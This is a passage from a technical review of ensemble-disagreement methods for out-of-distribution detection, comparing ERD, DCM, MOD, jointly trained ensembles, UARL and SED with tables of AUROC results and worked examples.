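Pretraining on a much larger image collection can work even better if that collection resembles the test data. Țifrea and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a large network already trained on ImageNet-21k. It scored 0.97 on split CIFAR-10, against 0.93 for five-member ERD, and 0.90 on split CIFAR-100, against 0.82. But ImageNet-21k includes the CIFAR classes, so the network had already learned about the objects that were meant to be novel. On split SVHN, ERD scored higher, 0.95 to 0.89.

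### Matching the score to the ensemble

ERD's results also depend on how the detector measures disagreement. Țifrea and colleagues compared the entropy of the average prediction with the pairwise score for both types of ensemble, each with five members. The table gives AUROC.

| ID / OOD | Known classes | Deep ensemble, entropy | Deep ensemble, pairwise | ERD, entropy | ERD, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
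| SVHN[0:4] / SVHN[5:9] | 5 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR10[0:4] / CIFAR10[5:9] | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR100[0:49] / CIFAR100[50:99] | 50 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 100 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The pairwise score raised ERD's average from 0.77 to 0.94 and slightly lowered the deep ensemble's. With entropy, ERD would have looked worse than an ordinary deep ensemble on average.

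The pairwise score helps more when there are more known classes, and a short calculation suggests why. When five members confidently predict five different classes, their average prediction gives each of those classes a probability of 0.2, for an entropy of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. With only five known classes, that is the maximum entropy, so no image can score higher than a novel image on which the members fully disagree.

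With 100 classes, the maximum entropy is $\ln 100$, or about 4.61. If all the members spread their probability evenly over the same ten classes on a difficult ID image, the entropy is 2.30, and the detector ranks this image as more suspicious than the novel one. The pairwise score is 0 for the ID image and 1 for the novel image. This is probably why entropy did worse than guessing on CIFAR-100 against house numbers, even though the members' disagreement separated the two datasets almost perfectly.

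Mutual information, which subtracts the members' own uncertainty, should avoid the problem too.

### A rerun with fewer novel images

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, reran ERD with the original training settings but got weaker results on near OOD. They compared it with the binary classifier and their method, DCM, which uses the same unlabeled set but only one network.

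DCM fine-tunes a classifier to give the correct labels on the training images and equal probabilities to all classes on the unlabeled ones. As in ERD, the labeled images counteract the false target on ID images but not on novel ones. In theory, with five classes and the default weight of 0.5 on the unlabeled images, the best possible network gives the correct class of an ID image a probability of

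$$\frac{1+0.5/5}{1+0.5}\approx 0.73$$

and every class of a novel image a probability of 0.2. The detector then flags images with low confidence.

| Method | Split CIFAR-10: AUROC | Split CIFAR-10: FPR@95 | Split CIFAR-100: AUROC | Split CIFAR-100: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network, largest probability | 0.757 | 78.6% | 0.754 | 68.8% |
| Binary classifier | 0.718 | 78.6% | 0.610 | 89.0% |
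| ERD, three networks | 0.793 | 72.5% | 0.713 | 75.4% |
| DCM, one network, largest probability | 0.812 | 66.0% | 0.743 | 67.3% |

ERD again beat the binary classifier on both splits. But its AUROC on split CIFAR-10 was 0.79 instead of 0.89, and on split CIFAR-100 it did worse than a single network that did not use the unlabeled set.

The composition of the batch may explain much of the difference. Choi and colleagues used 2,500 ID images and 500 novel ones, whereas the original experiment used 2,500 of each. On split CIFAR-10, each member therefore had four wrongly labeled images of known classes for every novel image. In the original experiment, there were slightly more novel images than wrongly labeled images of known classes.

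The low number of novel images can't be the whole explanation, because ERD reached 0.87 in the original paper's test, which had the same number of novel images (500) but only 500 ID images and far fewer wrong labels. That test also used five members instead of three and measured detection on the batch itself, so it doesn't prove that the proportion of novel images is responsible. Țifrea and colleagues found that ERD worked well over a broad range of proportions, while Choi and colleagues found that every method using the unlabeled set improved as the proportion of novel images grew.

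DCM slightly outperformed ERD without using disagreement, so most of ERD's benefit on these splits may come from learning the difference between labeled and unlabeled images while keeping the class labels, which one network can also do. DCM was also less sensitive to training time, and varying the number of fine-tuning epochs barely changed its AUROC.

The rerun's results on far OOD agreed with the original's. ERD's AUROC, averaged over four OOD datasets, was 0.995 with CIFAR-10 as ID and 0.991 with CIFAR-100. The binary classifier's was slightly lower, at 0.989 and 0.979.

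### Medical images

Țifrea and colleagues also tested ERD on a medical benchmark with three kinds of ID images: side-view chest X-rays, front-view chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. For each kind, one set of OOD images came from an unrelated domain, another contained images taken incorrectly, and a third showed diseases absent from training.

ERD++, here starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, averaged an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for plain ERD and 0.85 for the best earlier method. But six of the nine tests were easy for most methods, and the average does not show the large differences between the other three. The next table compares results on the novel diseases with the best of four representative earlier methods.

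| ID images | Best earlier method | ERD | ERD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the side | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Chest X-rays from the front | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

ERD failed most clearly on the frontal X-rays. Its AUROC of 0.46 was slightly worse than guessing, but the four earlier methods scored only 0.50 to 0.52, so the novel diseases were hard for all five methods to detect. Even on the side-view X-rays, where ERD had a large lead, its TNR@95 was only 0.17, which means the hospital would have to review 83% of the ordinary cases to catch 95% of the novel ones.

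The retinal result may overstate how well ERD recognizes a new disease. The novel photographs came from a different collection than the ID ones, so the members could have learned differences in the cameras or image processing.

The training labels were only "healthy" and "unhealthy", which limited each ensemble to two members. Țifrea and colleagues suggest that labels for individual diseases would help. They also measured detection on the same batches they used for fine-tuning, and half of each batch was OOD. A new disease would normally make up a much smaller share of a hospital's weekly X-rays.

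### What the unlabeled batch must contain

ERD needs some novel images in the batch because the members learn to disagree by training on them. Țifrea and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for very rare anomalies or for real-time detection, where each decision has to come before a batch is available. It is better suited to an outbreak, since several patients with the same new disease are likely to appear in the same week.

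If a batch contains no novel images, the operator can still use held-out ID images to set a threshold with a tolerable false positive rate. But the members will not have been trained on the next new disease and may well agree on images of it.

Detection carries over to corrupted versions of the novel images in the batch. Țifrea and colleagues fine-tuned with ordinary photographs of the novel classes, then tested on corrupted ones. On split CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over the types of corruption was 0.93 for mild corruption and 0.91 for severe corruption. The classes stayed the same, so this test doesn't show whether an ensemble that learned from dogs and frogs would also detect a class missing from the batch.

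The members can also learn to disagree on images that differ from the training data in unimportant ways. With mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data, five-member ERD had an average AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for a deep ensemble. ERD++ reached 0.91 even on CIFAR10v2, a newer set of photographs meant to follow the same distribution as the original. All these images belong to known classes, so flagging them is a false alarm under the convention that defines OOD by class. If a hospital replaced its X-ray machine, ERD could flag most of the new images, whether or not they showed a new disease.

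## Training penalties that reward diversity

ERD makes its members differ by giving them different labels. A more direct approach puts diversity into the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(f_k)-\lambda\,D(f_1,\dots,f_K;\,Q)$$

Here $f_1,\dots,f_K$ are the members and $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss. $D$ measures how much the members' predictions differ over a set of inputs $Q$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. Papers usually call the second term a diversity penalty because it penalizes similarity.

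A designer therefore has to choose a measure of disagreement, a weight for the penalty and a set of inputs to apply it to. MCD measures the difference between two entropies on an unlabeled set, while the spiking network's loss measures mutual information on blurred images. Papers often vary all three at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a result.

### What a larger weight does to the members

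Suppose two members classify one labeled ID image. The task loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a member gives the correct class, and $D$ is the total variation distance between the two predictions. With two classes, the loss is lowest when one member gives the correct class a probability of 1 and the other gives it

$$p=\min\Big(1,\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

Up to $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty has no effect, and both members give the correct class a probability of 100%. At $\lambda=1$, the second member's probability for that class falls to 50%. At $\lambda=2$, it falls to 25%, so the second member predicts the wrong class, and the disagreement score for this familiar image is 0.75.

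On labeled inputs, the task loss limits the damage from a diversity reward because it rises as a prediction moves away from the correct answer. On unlabeled inputs, nothing directly opposes the reward. Each member uses its own weights for both ID and OOD inputs, so a reward on unlabeled inputs can still change its ID predictions.

### Rewarding diversity on all possible inputs

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, wanted to prevent what they call uncertainty collapse, in which a few members happen to agree far from the training data. Their method, MOD (Maximize Overall Diversity), is for regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. Each member outputs a predicted value $\mu_k(x)$ and an estimate of the noise around it, and the loss is

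$$\mathcal L=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}(f_k)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mu_1(x),\dots,\mu_K(x))\big].$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is low when the prediction assigns high probability to the true value. $Q$ is uniform over the range of possible inputs, so each training step draws random inputs and rewards the members for differing on them.

A worst-case argument motivates the uniform $Q$. If there are $N$ possible inputs, the OOD distribution furthest from a uniform $Q$, measured by KL divergence, puts all its probability on a single input and is $\ln N$ away. Any other $Q$ gives some input a probability below $1/N$, and an OOD distribution entirely on that input is more than $\ln N$ away. The uniform distribution is therefore the safest guess if nothing is known about future OOD inputs.

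The penalty also applies to ID inputs, so its weight $\lambda$ matters. On a one-dimensional toy problem, four networks trained with $\lambda=3$ were uncertain where there were no training data and fairly certain near the data. With $\lambda=10$, they were uncertain everywhere, although their average prediction stayed accurate on ID inputs. An ordinary ensemble of 120 networks was still overconfident in one of the regions without data, so adding members did not replace the penalty.

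Jain and colleagues recommend using the largest penalty weight that doesn't worsen predictions on held-out in-distribution data. In their main experiments, they chose the weight using the negative log-likelihood on such data.

### Results on DNA, tables and faces

The largest test used 38 datasets, each recording how strongly one protein binds to every possible DNA sequence of eight bases. Four small networks trained on 300 sequences per protein. In one version, the OOD inputs were the 10% of sequences with the strongest binding, and in the other they were sequences made almost entirely of the bases G and C. A third test involved predicting people's ages from 2,000 photographs of men, with the oldest 10% of people as OOD. The table gives the NLL (lower is better).

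| Test | Ordinary ensemble, OOD | MOD, OOD | Ordinary ensemble, ID | MOD, ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, strongest binding is OOD | 0.749 | 0.715 | −0.427 | −0.431 |
| DNA, mostly G and C is OOD | −0.694 | −0.701 | −0.565 | −0.573 |
| Ages from faces | 1.310 | 1.129 | −0.219 | −0.231 |

MOD had the better OOD result for 26 of the 38 proteins in the first version and for 20 in the second. It was also tested on nine standard regression datasets, with the top 5% of target values treated as OOD. MOD beat the ordinary ensemble on six of these datasets for OOD inputs and on all nine for in-distribution inputs.

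ID performance did not suffer in these tests, partly because the researchers chose the weight with the best ID validation score. When they raised the weight further, ID performance fairly consistently got worse.

In the face results, OOD NLL also depended on both the measure of diversity and the inputs it was computed on. Rewarding the same variance only on the training photographs gave an OOD NLL of 1.263, compared with 1.129 for random inputs. An older penalty, which reduces the correlation between members' predictions on the training photographs, reached 1.173.

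None of these figures measures OOD detection. If a prediction is off by 1, widening its standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 lowers the NLL from 2.2 to 1.4. An ensemble that was overconfident on both ID and OOD inputs could therefore improve its NLL on both by becoming less certain everywhere, without distinguishing them any better. The sequences rich in G and C had a lower NLL than the ID sequences, so the networks predicted them well. Confidence on such inputs lowers the NLL, but a detector should flag them as OOD.

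A search experiment provides better evidence that MOD changed which inputs looked uncertain. The search repeatedly measured the DNA sequences with the highest sum of predicted binding and ensemble disagreement, so adding the same amount of disagreement to every sequence wouldn't change which ones were picked. The search ended closer to the best sequence with MOD than with the ordinary ensemble for 26 of 38 proteins, though better binding predictions could also explain part of this.

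### The claim that such methods fail with deep networks

Țifrea and colleagues group MOD with two methods from 2002 and 2010 that use unlabeled data to diversify an ensemble, and state that these "do not work with deep neural networks". They didn't include MOD in their main comparison, so they have no direct measurement to support this claim about it. MOD also doesn't fit well in this group, because it draws its unlabeled inputs at random and doesn't need a collected dataset.

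The opposing evidence doesn't refute them. The DNA networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the network for faces was small. Jain and colleagues didn't test the kind of classifier used in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and they didn't report an AUROC.

MOD may work less well on images than on DNA. Random DNA sequences are real sequences, and with only about 32,000 to choose from, training soon covers a good share of them. Random images are colored static, so members could learn to disagree on them and still agree on real photographs. MOD helped with faces, but nobody seems to have checked whether it helps a large classifier detect a near-OOD class.

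### Nearly 600 ensembles with diversity turned up or down

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, did test large classifiers, though for accuracy. They trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, most of them with four members. Some training losses rewarded diversity and others penalized it, using one of four measures on the labeled training images:

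- the variance of the probability that members give the correct class
- the average divergence between each member and the average of the others
- mutual information
- the Jensen gap, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction

The effect depended on the size of the networks. ResNet-8 and LeNet counted as small, and ResNet-18, VGG-11, WideResNet and DenseNet as large.

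| Change to training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward diversity | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Penalize diversity | Worse in 56% of 82, unchanged in 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

The large-network result also held on ImageNet, where the next section follows a penalty's strength step by step.

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the penalty's effect on confident, correct predictions. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01. If a penalty lowers one member's probability to 60%, the average falls to 89% and the loss rises to 0.11. Large networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence, so making them differ has little benefit. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, which leaves errors for the other members to correct.

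A diversity penalty would do no harm if it made members differ only where they were wrong, but that would require knowing in advance where those errors were. The researchers found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the penalty raised diversity the most.

This explanation also fits MOD's better results. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and Abe and colleagues found that even large regression ensembles can benefit from a diversity reward. MOD's success in predicting binding strength or age is therefore only weak evidence that such a reward would help classifiers.

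### What carries over to detection

The study measures predictive performance, not OOD detection. Its "out of distribution" tests measure how well the ensemble labels new or corrupted photographs of the training classes.

The finding about correct predictions still applies. When a penalty makes members differ on ID images that they would otherwise classify correctly, those images get higher disagreement scores. This causes false alarms unless OOD scores rise at least as much. Lower accuracy is also a warning sign, because the more errors members make, the more they can disagree on ID inputs.

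The study's finding that less diversity is harmless doesn't establish the same for OOD detection. An ensemble can lose diversity without losing accuracy, but a disagreement detector depends on how the members differ on OOD images, and the study didn't measure those differences for novel classes.

The results also concern penalties applied to training images. Rewarding diversity only on other inputs might reduce accuracy less, and the spiking network's penalty on blurred images barely reduced it.

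Abe and colleagues also built over 1,000 ensembles from independently trained networks. Some of these ensembles combined different architectures, which helped slightly when the members were equally good. Using better networks helped far more, even though their predictions were more similar. For accuracy, it is therefore usually better to improve the members before trying to make them more diverse.

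### Disagreement that cancels out

A penalty can also produce disagreement that reflects no difference in what the members have learned. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found this when they trained all the members together to minimize the loss of their averaged prediction. For squared error, that loss is exactly

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1K\sum_k(f_k-y)^2-\frac1K\sum_k(f_k-\bar f)^2,$$

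the members' average error minus their variance. Training on the averaged prediction is therefore the same as using a diversity penalty with a weight of 1.

Take two members and a target of 10:

| Predictions | Average error of the members | Diversity | Loss at $\lambda=0.5$ | Loss at $\lambda=1$ | Loss at $\lambda=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 and 7 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
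| 20 and 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −50 |

The average is 10 in every row, so the ensemble's answer never improves. With a weight of 0.5, the loss is lowest when both members are correct. With a weight of 1, the loss is the same in every row, so the members can drift apart as long as their errors cancel. With a weight of 1.5, the loss falls without limit as they move apart. Jeffares and colleagues prove that weights above 1 have this flaw for practically any loss that can grow without limit, including the usual classification loss.

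The effect is called learner collusion, though ordinary gradient descent is enough to produce it. On four regression datasets, diversity rose sharply as the weight approached 1. Subtracting a separate constant from each member's predictions, while keeping the ensemble's average the same, typically removed about half of that diversity, so much of the apparent disagreement was a fixed offset, like the 3 units in the table. Leaving out a few members at test time also increased the ensemble's error far more than usual, because the remaining members' errors no longer canceled.

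On ImageNet, jointly trained ensembles were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than ensembles of independently trained networks for all eight architectures tested. Leaving out random members at each training step, which was meant to prevent collusion, reduced diversity. But each member then learned from less data and became weaker, so the ensemble did not improve.

A fixed offset between members could make a detector worse. Suppose that two members agree on ID inputs, and that on OOD inputs each is 1 unit away from their average, in opposite directions. Their variance is 0 on ID inputs and 1 on OOD inputs, so it separates the two kinds of input perfectly. If we add 3 to the first member's output and subtract 3 from the second's, the variance becomes 9 on every ID input. On an OOD input, it becomes 16 if the original difference has the same direction as the offset, and 4 if it has the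 opposite direction. Half of the OOD inputs could then score lower than every ID input.

The offset is a problem because it applies to all inputs. An offset that appeared only on OOD inputs would make an excellent detector. Disagreement doesn't have to reflect real knowledge to be a good signal, and ERD's false labels are also arbitrary. The weight of 1 is a limit only when the reward and the task loss are computed on the same inputs. Jain and colleagues tried weights of up to 80 for MOD, which rewards diversity mostly on inputs outside the training set.

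### Pushing members apart at the edge of the training data

Instead of covering all possible inputs, a penalty can target those just outside the training data. The hope is that disagreement there will spread to inputs further away. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) do this for robot control in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*. They start from a 2020 method called DENN (diversely extrapolated neural networks), which adds noise to training inputs and gives each member $f_k$ an extra loss on the results:

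$$\lambda\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert f_k(x)-g(x)\rVert^2}{2\delta^2}\Big)$$

Here $g$ is a reference network trained once on the ordinary data. The exponential is 1 when the member matches the reference and shrinks as the distance between them grows. With $\delta=0.01$, it is 0.61 at a distance of 0.01 and only 0.01 at a distance of 0.03. The push away from the reference therefore fades once the member differs slightly from it, whereas MOD's reward keeps growing with distance.

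This term separates each member from the reference, but not from the other members. If $g$ predicts 5 and two members both move to 5.1, the penalty no longer applies to either, but their disagreement is still 0. The method relies on random starting weights to move the members in different directions.

The robot version, UARL (Uncertainty-Aware RL), applies the idea to critics, networks that estimate how much future reward an action will bring. A critic normally learns to match a target computed from the latest reward and its own estimate for the next step. UARL trains critics this way in familiar conditions, but penalizes each critic for matching its own target in simulated conditions just beyond them, such as a heavier robot. The disagreement score is the variance between the critics' estimates.

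Danesh and colleagues adjusted the diversity term's weight during training to keep the term at about 10% of the total loss. They also tried 1% to 20%, with three values of $\delta$. The robots earned the least reward with the highest weights and the largest $\delta$. They didn't measure detection in that comparison, so the best setting for detection could be different.

### How well the critics detected changes

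In the main detection test, a simulated four-legged robot was made several times heavier than in training. The researchers compared the critics' variance with its usual range on familiar runs. UARL separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at all three stages of training, as the range of familiar masses grew. Two rival methods with diverse critics did so only at some stages. The results are plots of variance, not AUROC values, so they can't be compared with those for image classifiers.

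In another test, the friction under a simulated robot jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 in the middle of a run. UARL's variance rose above its range on familiar data, while the variance of three other methods did not. But those methods had been trained on data with a friction of 0.8, so their low variance was arguably correct.

UARL also had an advantage, because its penalty used data with a friction of 0.6 and the change it detected was a larger shift in the same direction. This shows that disagreement can extend beyond the data used in the penalty, but not that critics trained on changes in friction would detect a faulty sensor.

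The team also used the score to decide when a real four-legged robot was ready to walk. They recorded ten runs under a safe default controller and used those recordings to compute the variance for the new controller. The variance was too high at first, but it fell below the threshold after they widened the simulated changes in body mass from ±1 kg to ±3 kg and trained further. The robot then completed every trial on three kinds of floor, including with a 3 kg load.

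The edge moves during this process because conditions that the penalty used at one stage become ordinary training data at the next, and the critics should then agree on them. An image classifier could follow the same procedure only if someone could produce images slightly outside the known classes. Noise and blur are easy to add, but they don't change an image's class.

### Making members look at different things

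A saliency-based penalty acts on the evidence behind the members' predictions, whereas all the penalties so far act on the predictions themselves. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an image affects a network's answer. It can be made, for example, by computing how much the score for a class changes with each pixel. The penalty can be the average cosine similarity between the members' maps, which trains members to rely on different parts of the image.

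Suppose one member recognizes trucks mainly by their wheels, giving them a weight of 0.9 and the cab 0.1, and another member reverses these weights. The cosine similarity of their maps is only 0.22, yet both can label a truck correctly with 99% confidence. The penalty is low, and so is the disagreement score, as it should be on an ID image. A tractor has wheels but a different cab, so the two members might disagree on its label.

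Diversifying features or gradients avoids the direct conflict between diversity and correct answers in the first example of this section. Abe and colleagues did not study these methods, so the harm they found for large networks may not apply. However, members may still agree on OOD images. If one member recognizes cats by their ears and another by their fur, both would call a dog with similar ears and fur a cat.

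## Raising diversity step by step on ImageNet

Raising the weight of a penalty on agreement until detection gets worse can show how much disagreement is too much. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) came close to doing this on the full ImageNet, with its 1.28 million training images, in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), adapts earlier methods that need a separate set of unlabeled OOD images. It trains members to disagree on difficult training images instead.

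### Disagreeing on a separate set of images

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train members one after another. The first learns from labeled ID images in the usual way. The second learns the same labels, but also receives a penalty for agreeing with the first on the OOD images. For one OOD image, the penalty is

$$A(p_1,p_2)=-\ln\Big[p_1(\hat y)\big(1-p_2(\hat y)\big)+p_2(\hat y)\big(1-p_1(\hat y)\big)\Big],$$

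where $\hat y$ is the class that one of the two members ranks first. If both give "cat" a probability of 90%, the sum in brackets is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second member lowers "cat" to 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20. The penalty grows without limit as both members become certain of the same class.

Training ensemble members to disagree is meant to make them rely on different features. Suppose color and shape predict the label equally well in the training data, and the first member uses only color. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the second will use only shape if the OOD data contain the combinations of color and shape missing from the training data.

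They also trained four members on CIFAR-10 classes 0 to 4, with classes 5 to 9 as the OOD set, and then showed them CIFAR-100 images. Most of the ensemble's predicted probabilities were below 0.7, while an ordinary deep ensemble often gave more than 0.9. Accuracy was 91.2%, against 92% for the deep ensemble. The comparison covers only confidence on OOD images, not how well the ensemble separated them from ID images.

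Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the OOD set is easy to tell from the training data, members may learn to recognize that set and disagree on it without using different features. This would not produce better features, but it could still help detection, as ERD's arbitrary labels do, if later OOD inputs resemble the set.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, object that disagreement alone doesn't require different features. In a two-class problem, one member could simply reverse the other's answers on the unlabeled images. Their method, DivDis, attaches several output layers to one network and trains their labels to be statistically independent over the unlabeled set:

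$$\mathcal L_{\text{MI}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

This is the mutual information between two members' labels across many images. It differs from the disagreement score of the same name, which concerns a single image. Independent members still agree by chance on half the images when there are two equally common classes, and on 0.1% when there are a thousand.

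A member that gave every unlabeled image the same label would also satisfy this loss, so DivDis has an extra term that keeps each member's label frequencies realistic. ERD deliberately trains members to give all novel images one label. They differ because DivDis is meant to produce several usable classifiers, from which a person picks the best by labeling a few images.

Both methods depend on a suitable unlabeled set. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) that accuracy on shifted data can drop sharply when that set is far from a "sweet spot" that differs between methods. Detection may be less sensitive to the choice of set. When Rubinstein and colleagues reran both methods on ImageNet with two different unlabeled sets, the AUROC changed by at most 0.004.

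### Disagreeing on hard training images

SED replaces the OOD set with the training images that the ensemble finds difficult. For $K$ members and $N$ labeled images, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_n\sum_k-\ln p_k(y_n\mid x_n)+\frac{\lambda}{NK(K-1)}\sum_n\alpha_n\sum_{i<j}A\big(p_i(x_n),p_j(x_n)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and $A$ is the penalty from *Agree to Disagree*. The weight $\alpha_n$ depends on $\ell_n$, the loss of the ensemble's combined prediction on image $n$, and on the average loss in the current batch $B$:

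$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\ell_b\Big)^2}$$

Squaring the average loss keeps the penalty weak at the start, when the members' mistakes are a poor guide to which images are hard. Suppose the average loss is 5 early in training and 0.5 later. An image with four times the average loss gets a weight of 20/25 = 0.8 early on and 2/0.25 = 8 later. Training treats these weights as constants, so it can't reduce the penalty by changing them.

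Every image keeps its classification loss, so on a hard image this loss rewards all members for giving the correct answer while the other term rewards them for giving different answers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* avoids this conflict by applying only one of the two terms to each image.

In a 2025 talk, Rubinstein and colleagues said that models tend to disagree on images that have more than one valid label, come from a class that contains another, or come from easily confused classes. These are all ambiguities between known classes, and SED relies on the disagreement extending to images from unknown classes.

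Weighting the penalty across all images worked better than applying it only to a set chosen in advance. Rubinstein and colleagues' fixed set was the 18,002 training images (1.4%) on which a pretrained network was less than 20% confident. The AUROC on OpenImages, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, was 0.911 with the fixed set and 0.941 with SED's weights.

Five members form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225, so to stay practical, SED applies the penalty to just one random pair per batch. With five members, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53. Rubinstein and colleagues describe training compute as independent of ensemble size, but only the number of pairs per batch stays constant. In their timings, a pass with fifty members took 2,189 seconds.

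SED also retrains only the last two layers of a vision transformer, and all members share the other layers, which stay frozen. Retraining only the last layer lowered the AUROC on OpenImages to 0.928. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that training a single layer is too simple a problem to have very different solutions. The shared network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so here too it may have already seen the "novel" classes.

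### A score that counts different answers

The Predictive Diversity Score (PDS) takes the highest probability that any member gives each class and adds these up:

$$\text{PDS}(x)=\sum_c\max_k p_k(c)$$

In the earlier horse example, the three members' highest probabilities were 0.1 for bird, 0.8 for cat and 0.8 for deer, so the PDS is 1.7. For the badly lit deer, each of the three members gave 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the PDS is 1, the minimum. When every member is certain, the PDS equals the number of different labels they predict.

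For two members, the PDS equals 1 plus the total variation distance, so it ranks images in the same order as the pairwise score. With more members, the two scores can rank images differently. If four members are certain of "cat" and one is certain of "dog", the PDS is 2, the same as for a three-to-two split. The pairwise score is 0.4 for the four-to-one split and 0.6 for the three-to-two split.

The printed formula divides this sum by the number of classes, which would make the score at most 0.005 for five members on ImageNet. The reported averages of 1.04 to 4.46 are clearly undivided sums. Scores for a set of example images range from 0.216 to 0.300, which would fit division by the number of members instead. The choice of divisor doesn't affect the AUROC, but a threshold chosen on one scale would not work on another.

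### From too little diversity to a moderate amount

The next table compares how well five-member ensembles detect novel classes, using images from OpenImages and nature photographs from iNaturalist. "Confidence" is the largest probability in the members' average prediction, and low values are treated as a sign of a novel class. "Labels" is the average number of different labels the five members give an image.

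| Ensemble and score | ID accuracy | Labels, ID | Labels, OpenImages | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, confidence | 85.5% | 1.05 | 1.23 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Deep ensemble, PDS | 85.5% | 1.05 | 1.23 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Varied training settings, PDS | 85.5% | 1.04 | 1.33 | 0.926 | 0.889 |
| *Agree to Disagree*, PDS | 85.2% | 1.11 | 1.91 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
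| SED, PDS | 82.9% | 1.36 | 4.11 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The deep ensemble's members were too alike. Its average PDS was 1.10 on both ID images and OpenImages, and the score detected little, although confidence from the same members worked well. The members were alike partly because, to match SED's compute, they also shared everything except their last two layers, which left them less room to differ than five separate networks would have.

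Varying training settings, such as the learning rate, between members raised the AUROC on OpenImages from 0.589 to 0.889 without increasing the number of labels per ID image. The average PDS rose to 1.17 on ID images and 1.38 on OpenImages, a gap that the deep ensemble lacked.

SED raised disagreement much further, but its AUROC was only 0.006 and 0.002 above that of *Agree to Disagree*, and its ID accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower. Its main advantage is that it needs no unlabeled OOD set. Confidence is also competitive, reaching AUROCs of 0.969 and 0.923 for the ensemble with varied settings, which had no diversity penalty.

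*Agree to Disagree* had an average PDS of 1.15 on both ID images and iNaturalist, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.971. A few ID images with very high scores could explain this, or the averages and AUROCs could come from different ensembles.

In SED's ensembles, the members' average energy was a useful signal as well as their disagreement. It matched the PDS on iNaturalist at 0.977, but reached only 0.908 on OpenImages. Mutual information scored just 0.586 on iNaturalist and 0.576 on OpenImages, which is surprisingly low for another measure of disagreement. Rubinstein and colleagues don't explain why.

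### Five labels for every ID image

A different SED ensemble did best on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Its five members gave five different labels to practically every image, including ID ones.

| Images | Labels | Average PDS | AUROC against ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 5.00 | 3.98 | |
| Mildly corrupted | 5.00 | 4.16 | 0.681 |
| Severely corrupted | 5.00 | 4.46 | 0.894 |

If five members give an image five different labels, at most one can be right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 20%. The ensemble's accuracy was 1.0%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among a thousand classes. Even so, no other ensemble in the comparison had an AUROC above 0.643 on mild corruption or 0.861 on severe corruption.

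Although the members of this ensemble disagree on every image, the PDS was still lower on ID images than on OOD images. The PDS reflects how confident the members are in their conflicting answers, as well as whether their labels differ. A detector that flagged any difference in labels would flag every image, which is the failure that the simple form of the argument predicts.

This could happen if each of the five members assigns probability $a$ to a different label and all members spread the remaining probability in the same way over other classes. The PDS is then $5a+(1-a)=1+4a$, so the averages in the table correspond to $a$ of about 75% on ID images, 79% on mildly corrupted ones and 87% on severely corrupted ones. The detector would then be measuring how much probability the members assign to their different labels, even though those labels are nearly always wrong.

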